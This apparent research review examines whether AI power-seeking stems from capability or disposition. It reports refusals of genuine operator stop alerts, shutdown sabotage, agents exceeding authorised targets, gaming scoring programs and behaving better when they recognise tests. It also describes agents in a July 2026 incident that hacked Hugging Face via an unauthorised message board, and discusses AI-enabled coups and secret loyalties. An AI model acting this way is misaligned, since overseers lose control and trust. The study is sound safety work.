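Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert with an instruction to abandon their current task and a code from the system prompt to show that it was genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%. The researchers didn't count these refusals as power-seeking. Claude usually argued that the alert must come from an impostor because it had arrived as a user's message and not from the system. This suspicion is reasonable, since an agent that obeys anyone who quotes the right code is easy to hijack. Still, the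 alerts were genuine, and from the operator's point of view an agent that won't stop, for whatever reason, has kept control of the computer.

### Changing a model's disposition

All these comparisons are limited because two models usually differ in both capability and training. Researchers can get around this by changing one model's disposition while leaving its abilities roughly unchanged.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered one way to do this by accident. They fine-tuned models, which means training finished models further on a small set of examples, to write computer code with security flaws. The models then began to recommend dangerous actions in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Others have since produced it in smaller models and with other training data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and have linked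 it to cheating during training.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, looked at what happens to power-seeking inside the model. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For each of seven traits, including power-seeking, they wrote five system prompts that expressed the trait and five that contradicted it, and combined each with 30 questions. If h₊ and h₋ are the model's average internal activity under the two sets of prompts, the direction for the trait is

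d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖.

During fine-tuning, the researchers repeatedly measured how far the model's average activity on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. A single line accounted for 78.6% of the variation between training runs. Movement along it meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

Harmless training on mathematics problems moved some models the same way, but not as far. Distance alone wasn't enough to identify the dangerous models, either. Two versions of the Llama model had moved equally far, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the one trained on subtly misleading professional advice. Using all seven traits, Nghiem and colleagues could predict which versions had become dangerous with an error rate of about 2%.

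Nobody had trained these models to seek power. A thousand training examples about something else changed their disposition, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that capability alone determines it. The finding also makes the disposition hypothesis less reassuring than it can sound, since developers don't necessarily control a disposition that training produces.

Both halves of the comparison call for caution. The seven directions overlap, so a general shift towards harmful behaviour would partly register as power-seeking even if the model had no specific tendency to seek power. Nghiem and colleagues chose training settings that kept the answers coherent. This rules out a complete breakdown, but the models may still have been less skilled than before.

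A second method, steering, doesn't retrain the model at all. Researchers calculate a direction like the one above and add it to the model's internal activity while it is writing an answer:

new activity = old activity + λd.

A positive λ promotes the trait, a negative one suppresses it, and λ = 0 leaves the model unchanged. Chen and colleagues (2025) called directions for character traits "persona vectors" and used them to predict and reduce the changes in character that fine-tuning causes.

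*DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) steered two models towards and away from power-seeking, using the questions from Perez and colleagues. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 (no sign of power-seeking) to 4.

| Model | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 1.83 | 3.11 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.24 | 1.62 | 2.70 |

With the same training and stored knowledge, Llama could seem almost indifferent to power or fairly eager for it, depending on how it was steered. Torop and colleagues chose a steering strength that made no more than 3% of answers in a validation set ungrammatical or incoherent, but they didn't test whether the steered models were worse at reasoning or writing code.

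Steering is less dependable than the averages suggest. In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested steering with yes-or-no questions about six traits, including the desire to create allies. By choosing which layers to steer for each question, they raised the average probability that a Llama model would give the ally-seeking answer from 81% to 97%. In another model, Aya, on questions where the model wasn't already almost certain, steering the same layers every time had the opposite of the intended effect on three of the six traits. Very strong steering could also make the text incoherent.

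Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of questions and found that steering was more reliable when the example pairs used to calculate the steering vector differed in a similar way. If the examples of power-seeking have little in common, their average may not represent anything the model uses. This could easily be a problem because "power-seeking" covers wanting money, wanting influence and not wanting to be switched off.

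A model's answers also may not match its actions. A model that says it would like to run the company is like a person who ticks "strongly agree" on a leadership questionnaire, and it may not take the credits when it has the chance. Nelwan and Wicaksono point out that a matching yes or no doesn't even tell us whether the model's explanation would express the same trait. To test actions directly, researchers could steer a model towards and away from power-seeking and then give it the office tasks from *Instrumental Choices*. If the rate of forbidden shortcuts rose and fell with the steering while the rate of completed tasks stayed the same, that would be much better evidence for the disposition hypothesis than questionnaire answers.

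### What developers report about current models

The models in these studies are no longer the most capable. For newer models, the main sources are system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model before releasing it. These cards seldom include a separate score for power-seeking. For example, the alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for obeying restrictions, avoiding deception and behaving well in realistic work environments, but none for power-seeking.

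The most relevant result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 informed the test. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its target 48% of the time when OpenAI ran it without production safeguards. The more capable GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

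If capability alone produced this behaviour, Astra should have done worse than Sol. The result suggests that training can more than offset any tendency towards it that comes with greater capability, at least in situations like those tested. It is less clear how far this extends to other situations. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added an explanation of how the test relates to Astra's training, and warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". After an embarrassing incident, a company has good reason to train its next model not to repeat it, and a model can learn to avoid one mistake without becoming more restrained in general.

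Anthropic's reports don't show a steady trend with capability either. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than recent models from its more capable Opus and Mythos classes, but that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests.

An outside test gave less favourable results for the model that underlies both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Andon Labs runs Vending-Bench, in which an AI agent manages a simulated vending machine business. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had behaved deceptively and sought power in the simulation, that Opus 4.8 was an improvement, and that Fable 5 was a step back. The results from Anthropic's broad set of tests and from this single competitive simulation could both be accurate, because a model that behaves well as an assistant might still be ruthless when its only instruction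 is to make money.

Anthropic still rates the risk from misalignment as low for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed review of that model's card. But such ratings also depend on a model's capabilities and the company's monitoring, so a low rating doesn't mean that the model has little tendency to seek power. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that relevant propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, reassuring results from a series of models would be a poor guide to the next one.

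### Scenarios built to produce bad behaviour

Critics of this research argue that the scenarios create the behaviour they are supposed to detect. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, in which enthusiastic researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield's team argued that the AI studies often lacked clear hypotheses and proper controls.

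In tests of shutdown resistance, researchers reported that models solving simple math problems often sabotaged a mechanism that was about to switch them off. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a follow-up analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. The models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it wasn't clear which instruction took priority.

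Searching for a scenario that produces misbehaviour can also mislead researchers who use a control. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever the scenario says. A researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, and runs each version 20 times. There is about a 79% chance that the model will misbehave in three or more of the 20 runs of at least one version, a rate of 15% or higher. If the researcher picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back to around 5%. The threat will seem to have caused the misbehaviour, even though the higher rate was due to chance.

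*Propensity Inference* had this problem too. Its first workplaces produced almost no misbehaviour, so the researchers revised them until some appeared. To limit the risk of tuning the workplaces to one expected result, they tested each revision on randomly chosen models and random combinations of features. This makes their comparisons between features more trustworthy, but it doesn't make the workplaces typical, as the researchers acknowledge.

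Their study, which has controls and research questions stated in advance, was designed partly in response to criticisms by Summerfield and colleagues. *Instrumental Choices* addresses the same criticisms by changing one condition at a time and checking files and account balances for evidence of a shortcut, so its results depend less on how someone interprets a transcript. Researchers can also defend contrived scenarios as a way to find out whether a safeguard can fail. One failure is enough to show that it can, though it doesn't show how often failures happen.

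The complaint about theory is harder to answer. Instrumental convergence is a claim about why agents act, and these tests record only what they do. A model that moves another team's credits may have worked out that more resources would help, or it may have copied a habit of cutting corners from its training text. *Propensity Inference* acknowledges that it had no explicit account of what the models believed about their situation, and that its results aren't direct evidence about instrumental convergence. Both explanations are worrying, but they predict different things about a more capable model. If the model is calculating, it should take more shortcuts as it gets better at finding ones that work, whereas if it is copying a habit, better training examples might be enough to stop it.

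### Models that recognise a test

A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse if it treats the scenario as fiction and plays the part it thinks the author wants. In *Instrumental Choices*, only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained a clear remark about being in a test, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In ten of those 11, the model didn't take the shortcut.

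Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts from the company's automated audit of Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that the system card gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even whether it got better or worse.

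*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task where models tend to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it measured cheating in a single environment, not power-seeking. It still gives a reason to doubt very low power-seeking scores for the newest models, since they may behave better when they know they are being tested.

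Test recognition is a particular problem for anyone who wants to know whether power-seeking rises with capability. Suppose that a weak model and a strong one both seek power in 10% of situations they take to be real and in 2% of those they recognise as tests. If the weak model recognises 10% of tests and the strong model 40%, their measured rates will be 9.2% and 6.8%. The stronger model will look more restrained, although the two behave identically in ordinary use. Better recognition of tests could also explain part of a measured improvement from one generation of models to the next.

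Researchers can reduce the bias by making tests more like real work, but models are also getting better at telling the two apart. They can also compare test results with records of what agents do in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test and nobody designed the situation to tempt it.

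## Who takes the lead in groups of AI agents

Unlike people in a group, copies of one AI model all have equal ability. They also start with the same dispositions. If one copy ends up directing the rest, the cause must be chance or its situation, such as what it read first, what role somebody gave it or how long it could keep working. Researchers need groups that mix different models to find out whether ability or disposition brings influence.

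### Copies of the same model

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran hundreds of teams, each made up of copies of one model, mostly Qwen3.8-27B. Each team had 2 to 32 agents and usually worked for 12 hours on a hard technical problem, such as proving a theorem or speeding up code for graphics chips. The agents shared a forum, but nobody gave them roles or a manager.

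Leaders hardly ever emerged. The researchers counted the instructions that agents addressed to a named teammate. Only 149 of 707 runs contained at least eight, and one agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only five of those 149. The agent that gave the most instructions typically gave about a third, which may be no more than chance in a small team. If five agents gave ten instructions at random, the busiest would give nearly four on average.

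All five runs with a lasting leader came from small teams searching for the source of groundwater contamination. In the run that Wang and colleagues read in full, one of the five agents found a promising region. Eight minutes later, a second agent thanked it and began dividing up the remaining work. The second agent led for about five hours and gave 31 of the team's 56 instructions. It made the first agent wait for about fifty minutes, then took over that agent's part of the search. The team finished fourth out of ten teams of its size.

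The leader in this case was an organiser, not the best performer. More generally, agents didn't defer to their highest-scoring teammate, who received 17.5% of the agreements and the same share of the rejections.

Teams of ten agents with an appointed manager performed worse than leaderless teams on the three tasks compared, and even worse than agents working separately. But the workers could communicate only through the manager, so the problem may have been their lack of contact with each other rather than the manager's authority.

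*Silo-Bench* (2026) tested groups of 2 to 100 agents on tasks that required them to pool information. An agent counted as an emergent leader if it received more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. Such leaders didn't consistently help, and on the hardest tasks the leader seemed to receive more information than it could handle. Receiving many messages is a weak sign of power, though, since a receptionist may get more messages than the chief executive.

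### Groups of different models

Larger models can gain influence without trying to lead. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put models of different sizes in groups and measured whose opinion the group's consensus resembled. Across seven model families, the group moved towards the larger model's opinion. The task had no correct answer and required no prior knowledge, so the larger model couldn't have gained influence by being right. The researchers attribute its influence to larger models responding more strongly to patterns in a conversation and amplifying the majority view they find there. This is evidence that capability can bring power, but not that it makes a model seek power.

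Model size doesn't always determine which agent leads a group. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) ran a 20-round discussion among five different models. Some models had much more influence than others, and the models' starting opinions played a central role in who influenced whom. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) compared how easily a model changed its answer when its peer was a different model versus a copy of itself. With a different model as its peer, gpt-20b was 17% to 79% less susceptible, depending on the dataset, while the larger llama-70b was at least 13% more susceptible.

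People who speak for longer tend to emerge as leaders, but talking a lot can also be a disadvantage. In *Time to Talk* (2025), human players and one AI agent played Mafia, a game in which the group tries to identify and vote out hidden enemies. Players who talked a lot were more likely to be voted out. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) also used hidden roles, and found that persuasive models could steer the discussion but might attract suspicion. More persuasive models didn't consistently produce better results for their group. In ordinary teamwork, where nobody is looking for a traitor, talking more might still help an AI agent take the lead.

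An assigned role has some effect. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) gave pairs of agents roles of unequal status, such as school principal and teacher. With Llama 3.1 8B, persuasion succeeded in 26.6% of conversations when the high-status agent spoke first and 20.5% when the low-status agent did. But in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), where groups discussed which cards to select, introducing a "teacher" made the discussion more rigid rather than simply letting that agent dominate. The AI agents in that study also followed their peers more closely than people did.

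Once an agent becomes the leader, its disposition can affect the whole group. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) made one agent the leader in Port of Mars, a game in which players collect points for themselves but must also maintain a shared settlement. Groups with more self-interested leaders survived more often, apparently because those leaders pressed the others to contribute to maintenance.

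How the leader got the role matters too. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) compared elected leaders, fixed leaders and no leader, in groups that included 8 or 20 agents. In one set of runs, 93% of groups with an elected leader survived, compared with 80% of leaderless groups and 53% of those with a fixed leader. A fixed leader was better than none only in a harder set, where 40% of groups with an elected leader survived, compared with 28% of those with a fixed leader and 0% of leaderless groups.

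### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

A much larger group than the teams above formed by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. Many acted outside their permitted environment, communicating on an unauthorised message board and breaking into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the records.

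*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it asked other agents for ideas. About ten hours later, a second agent introduced itself. It had the same task but a much larger remaining budget, so it could work longer. The first agent sent it a file of notes and passed on its research.

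The newcomer became the main coordinator of several large projects. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was about 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as it became less active and other coordinators emerged. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it. These numbers are approximate, partly because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.

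An equal share among 1,200 agents would be less than 0.1%, so 10% is a lot for one agent. But other agents sent the remaining 90%, so the coordinator was more like the busiest of several managers than a ruler. It also had no winning coalition to reward. Agents seem to have accepted its assignments because they expected the work to be useful or were inclined to cooperate.

The coordinator's position and resources explain its influence better than its ability does. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so the coordinator probably ran on the same model as most of the agents it directed. It differed from them by arriving early, inheriting a file of findings and having the budget to finish long projects. Other agents also had large budgets, so a large budget wasn't enough by itself. A longer run lets an agent achieve more, but this advantage came from how OpenAI set up the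 test, not from greater skill.

Some agents gained influence through what they achieved, much as people gain influence through prestige. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers quickly became an important coordinator of the attack. But hundreds of near-identical agents were working on the problem, so which one succeeded first was partly luck.

### Whether disposition explains who joined

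Most of the agents on the board ran on an internal research model that Wijk and colleagues describe as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full report. If the two models were equally capable, a gap this large would suggest that disposition caused it.

The research model and Sol seem to have differed in both capability and disposition. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI called the research model "even more capable" than Sol. OpenAI's technical report describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to Sol, but models of similar size can differ in ability. The report also says that OpenAI trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

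A search for agents that had interacted with the board found 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol, but Wijk and colleagues don't report how many agents OpenAI launched on each, so we can't tell which model's agents were more likely to use it. If OpenAI launched 10,000 on each, 10.7% of the research model's agents used the board, compared with 1.2% of Sol's. If it launched 10,000 on the research model and 1,000 on Sol, Sol's agents were slightly more likely to use it, at 12.2%. Sol also often went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's later test, so its small share of the activity is poor evidence of restraint.

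Stronger evidence for disposition comes from changes to a single model's training or instructions. OpenAI found that the research model learned during training to communicate with other agents through improvised channels, and that the more serious cases became much more common as training went on. OpenAI believes this behavior came from training in which collaboration was useful. The model also became more capable during training, so this evidence doesn't fully separate disposition from capability.

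In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that running a model with the software and system prompt used in OpenAI's products could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. The model's ability was the same, so capability alone can't explain the behaviour.

The situation also mattered. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. In the office tests described earlier, models likewise took forbidden shortcuts mainly when the official procedure couldn't succeed. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

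### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The table leaves out one technical category.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored their tasks | 97 |
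| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents were trying to pass their own task, or at least appear to. But across the incident, agents also shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to end their own runs. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

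Many of these volunteers had little budget left or expected to fail anyway, so they weren't giving up much. Other agents sometimes pressured them to go through with it. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments cancelled its own because it judged the risk to its task too high. OpenAI's training for collaboration may also have made the volunteers willing to help, but the investigators didn't test this.

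Agents also followed one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. They often recognised that the attack was out of scope, and at least one refused to take part for that reason. Another reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

This was power-seeking by the definition used here, because the agents acted to gain credentials and control over computers, which their role didn't allow. The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials also fit the idea of instrumental convergence, since these would be useful for many purposes. The coordinator also went beyond its role by directing other agents when it was supposed to be working alone.

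The agents showed little sign of valuing power for its own sake. The first agent handed over its research when an agent with more resources arrived, and the coordinator reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything". Agents that ended their own runs gave up any power they had. But a group can seek power even if its members don't try to keep it for themselves, just as an army whose soldiers are willing to die can conquer a country. A test that only measures whether agents protect themselves would not detect power-seeking by the group.

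The incident also weakens the reassuring claim that AI systems would benefit from power only if their goals were large-scale or long-term. These agents wanted to pass a test, and their runs lasted days at most, but that was long enough for power to be useful, and many of them had no legitimate way to pass.

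## Which human findings carry over to AI agents

A finding about people carries over to AI agents only if its cause also applies to them. For example, Swedish chief executives were taller than other men, but this finding doesn't carry over because AI models have no height. Most cases are harder to judge because a finding about people usually has several causes, and AI agents share only some of them.

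### Intelligence beyond the human range

Among people, intelligence correlates only modestly with leadership, at .21 to .27. The strongest objection to applying this result to AI is that an AI system might eventually differ from people in intelligence far more than people differ from each other. Nearly everyone is within 45 IQ points of the average, and a weak correlation within that range is little evidence of how much a far larger gap would matter.

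The formula for range restriction shows how much this could matter. If intelligence spread u times as widely as it does among people, a correlation of r would become

ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

If the correlation between intelligence and power is .27, it rises to .64 when the spread in intelligence is three times as wide, and to .94 when the spread is ten times as wide. Each extra point of intelligence still adds the same amount of power, and luck and personality have the same effects as before. The correlation rises because larger differences in intelligence account for more of the differences in power.

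If the relation stays a straight line, as the formula assumes, an agent ten standard deviations above the human average would be expected to have more power than 99.7% of people. It would have to be about 23 standard deviations above average to be expected to match the most powerful of eight billion people. But the studies of middle managers and chief executives conflict on whether the line stays straight even within the human range, and nobody can say how many standard deviations above the human average a given model is. The objection is a good reason not to treat the small human correlation as a limit, but it gives no estimate to replace it.

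### What the comparison with other apes shows

People usually look to other species for evidence about larger gaps. *How Smart Are Humans?* sets out a common version of the argument: humans can build computers and travel to space while other animals can't, so the range of possible intelligence must be very wide, and humans are probably not at the top of it. Chimpanzees' survival also now depends largely on what people decide to do with their forests.

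This is a single case, though. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds no general pattern of smarter animals controlling less intelligent ones. Leopards, for example, sometimes kill the chimpanzees that live alongside them.

Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution at Harvard, argues instead that people are "not innately smart enough to explain the immense success of our species", as quoted in the Kirkus review of his 2015 book, *The Secret of Our Success*. He thinks people succeed because they copy one another, keep what works and add to it over many generations. He calls the result a collective brain. Its power depends partly on how many people belong to it and how well connected they are, according to Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016).

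Some useful knowledge is hard for any one person to work out. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it edible. Someone who skipped part of the process might taste nothing wrong and still suffer serious harm over the years, so it is safest to do what one's elders did.

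Tests on apes offer some support for Henrich. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises a comparison by Herrmann and colleagues, in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world and much better on social ones. But children that age are still developing, so this doesn't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects that researchers in such studies tested the apes in cages and the children outside them, which could have lowered the apes' scores. Collins (2016), in *Henrich’s The Secret of Our Success*, notes that a trained chimpanzee often beats people at remembering the order of briefly flashed digits, but he appears to doubt that chimpanzees match humans in raw brain power.

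The evidence on population size is also mixed. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports Henrich's point that the more populous islands of Polynesia and Oceania had richer sets of traditional tools. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and large groups can be less innovative than small ones.

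*The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) reports an experiment that separated the contribution of reasoning from that of shared knowledge. Students played a 45-minute computer game in which they combined simple materials into tools and used the tools to build a totem pole. Some played alone, and others in groups of six where they could see what the rest had discovered and how. The researchers also ran bots that tried combinations at random.

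| Average score | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random bots | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

Sharing knowledge roughly doubled the bots' scores but multiplied people's by eight. Reasoning multiplied scores by 3.5 for people playing alone and by 15 for people in groups. Each made the other more valuable, so reasoning and shared knowledge aren't really rival explanations of human success. The exact ratios mean little, since animals act far more sensibly than random bots, and the students may have been helped by already knowing about axes and logs.

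AI agents have both ingredients. They start with much of human culture because they learn from a large part of what people have written, and they can pass on a file of notes in seconds, as agents did in the July incident. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that AI still can't repeat the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because humans went from having no symbolic language or cumulative technology to having both, which he calls a "zero-to-one difference". People already have both, though AI systems might use them better.

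One commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* replies that humans probably have a primitive version of whatever gave them their advantage, because they took over the world about as soon as they were able to. Another adds that even AI systems no cleverer than people could copy themselves, run faster and return to a saved state. If Vinding is right, people are less likely to be as helpless against AI as chimpanzees are against humans, but they could lose control of their institutions long before the gap was that wide.

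The comparison with apes is also about having power rather than seeking it. People took over the apes' forests for farmland and timber, and few wanted to rule chimpanzees. At most, the comparison supports the worry that far more capable AIs could end up in control while pursuing other goals.

### Capable populations

Patel doubts that intelligence brings an individual much power, but he thinks it matters more for whole societies. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who claims that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national outcomes. His example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in much the same way, through ordinary business.

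The data on national IQ are poor. The best-known figures, compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn, rely on small or unrepresentative samples for many countries and on guesses based on neighbouring countries for many others. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because better schools, nutrition and health raise test scores, and rich countries can afford more of all three.

Even with perfect data, the strong national correlation wouldn't show that intelligent people make their neighbours richer, because averaging over many people cancels out individual luck and so raises the correlation. Suppose that IQ correlates at .27 with income among individuals, that nobody's intelligence affects anyone else's income, and that we compare groups of 1,000 people whose average IQs vary a third as much as individual IQs do. If luck is independent from person to person, the groups' average IQs and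 average incomes will correlate at about .95. To show that intelligence has wider benefits, researchers would have to find that a point of average IQ adds more to a nation's income per head than a point of individual IQ adds to a person's income.

It's still plausible that capable populations gain power, since engineers build on one another's work and AI agents could too. But copies of one model may make a worse collective brain than the same number of people. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three things that affect innovation in a group: how large and well connected it is, how accurately its members pass on knowledge, and how much their ideas and practices differ. Copies do very well on the first two, but their ideas and practices probably differ little. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, five out of six group members typically contributed a discovery that nobody else in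 their group had made. Copies that all try the same idea first would gain less from working together, though developers can give them different instructions or mix several models.

### Motives

Humans probably evolved to want status because it helped their ancestors survive and raise children. AI models have no such ancestry, as Zador and LeCun pointed out. But they learn to predict text written by people who wanted status, including memoirs of ambitious politicians and novels about scheming courtiers. A model can learn how an ambitious person talks and acts without having a constant drive for status. A system prompt or a little further training can then make that behavior more or less likely.

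Training on long tasks is a more direct source of power-seeking. If developers reward an agent for finishing a week's work, they also reward it for persisting, getting past obstacles and acquiring the access it needs. The forbidden shortcuts in the office tests fit this explanation, since a person with no interest in status might also take a forbidden shortcut to meet a deadline.

The finding that people's desire for power is largely separate from their intelligence therefore seems to carry over to AI agents. The reasons so many capable people don't seek power carry over less well. McClelland thought the achievement motive didn't help senior managers because it comes with a liking for hands-on work and quick feedback, but an AI agent trained to complete tasks needn't have either preference. The coordinator in the July incident delegated readily when that seemed the best way to get results.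 Many people also turn down promotion to keep their evenings free, which isn't a reason for an AI agent to do so.

Fear of punishment also restrains people. As *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out, the state can't meaningfully put an AI agent on trial or in jail. Developers can shut a model down or retrain it, but this deters the model only if training has made it care about its future, which would also give it a reason to resist shutdown. Developers therefore have to rely less on threats and more on training models not to want what they shouldn't take.

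Selfish and aggressive people gain no extra power because colleagues remember who treated them badly and stop helping. This check applies only partly to AI agents. An agent that starts every conversation afresh with a new customer is always making a first impression, which is when narcissists did best. But millions of customers use the same model, so a reputation for deceiving people could hurt every copy at once.

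### Selection

In firms, people usually decide whether to apply for a powerful job, and then someone else decides whether to give it to them. AI models don't apply for their roles. Developers choose which version to release, and customers choose what to connect it to. A model can therefore receive a great deal of authority without trying to get any, much as Gerald Ford became president without having run for the office.

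Capability could therefore bring more power to AI systems than it does to people. One reader of Patel's essay argued that the institutions that make AI systems smarter also deploy them in the economy, research and defence, whereas a brilliant person may not have been put in charge of anything. The reader has a point, but an AI system with authority to run a warehouse can't necessarily keep control of it when the owner objects.

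Selection can also increase power-seeking by accident. If a developer trains 100 versions of a model and releases the one that completes the most tasks, that version will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average in task completion. If task completion correlates at .2 with a tendency to take excessive permissions, the released version's expected level of that tendency is 0.5 standard deviations above average (.2 × 2.5). The same arithmetic explains why powerful people are usually somewhat more intelligent than average.

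Developers can test each version of an agent in thousands of situations and reject those that overreach. Few employers can do this, and a company may know a candidate for promotion only from meetings and appraisals. But if the versions can recognise a test, the developer may end up selecting the ones that best hide a tendency to overreach. Similarly, an insecure autocrat who tries to promote only officers without ambition may end up promoting those who hide it best.

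### Whether rulers would still need supporters

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove a ruler's need for human supporters, on which selectorate theory depends. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at things like strategy, weapons development and hacking, and they describe three dangers:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person.
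- Someone inside an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty, which those models then build into their successors.
- A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup.

The first danger challenges the theory most directly. According to Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, an army can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by declining to defend him against an uprising. Machines that reliably obeyed him would do neither. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same argument about state officials, who can abandon a ruler they dislike.

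In a comment on Roff (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression*, a reader suggested that even modest autonomous weapons could reduce the number of loyal troops a regime needs. Under the selectorate formula, this would save a ruler almost nothing unless she needed no supporters at all. The ruler in the earlier example has to spend about $100 million a year on her 1,000 supporters. If she needed only ten, she would still have to spend about $100 million, because a challenger could also divide his whole offer among ten people, which would raise each supporter's price to about $10 million. Partial automation would still matter, because ten people are less likely than 1,000 to include someone who refuses a terrible order.

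Davidson and his co-authors note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives more extreme examples, including the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Such small forces win because everyone else stands aside, often out of confusion or fear of bloodshed. So rulers have never needed many people to fight for them at the decisive moment, only for many people not to resist. A large automated army under one person's control would make other people's consent less important.

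*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that AI agents can't be loyal supporters, because they lack the feelings that make people loyal and can't suffer for disobeying. It predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, partly because automation will also leave many citizens redundant and angry. The claim about loyalty seems too quick. A rival can't frighten or bribe a system that doesn't respond to fear or money, and whether the system obeys depends on its training and on who controls its instructions. 80,000 Hours points out that strikes and uprisings by angry citizens would have little effect if machines did all the work and fighting.

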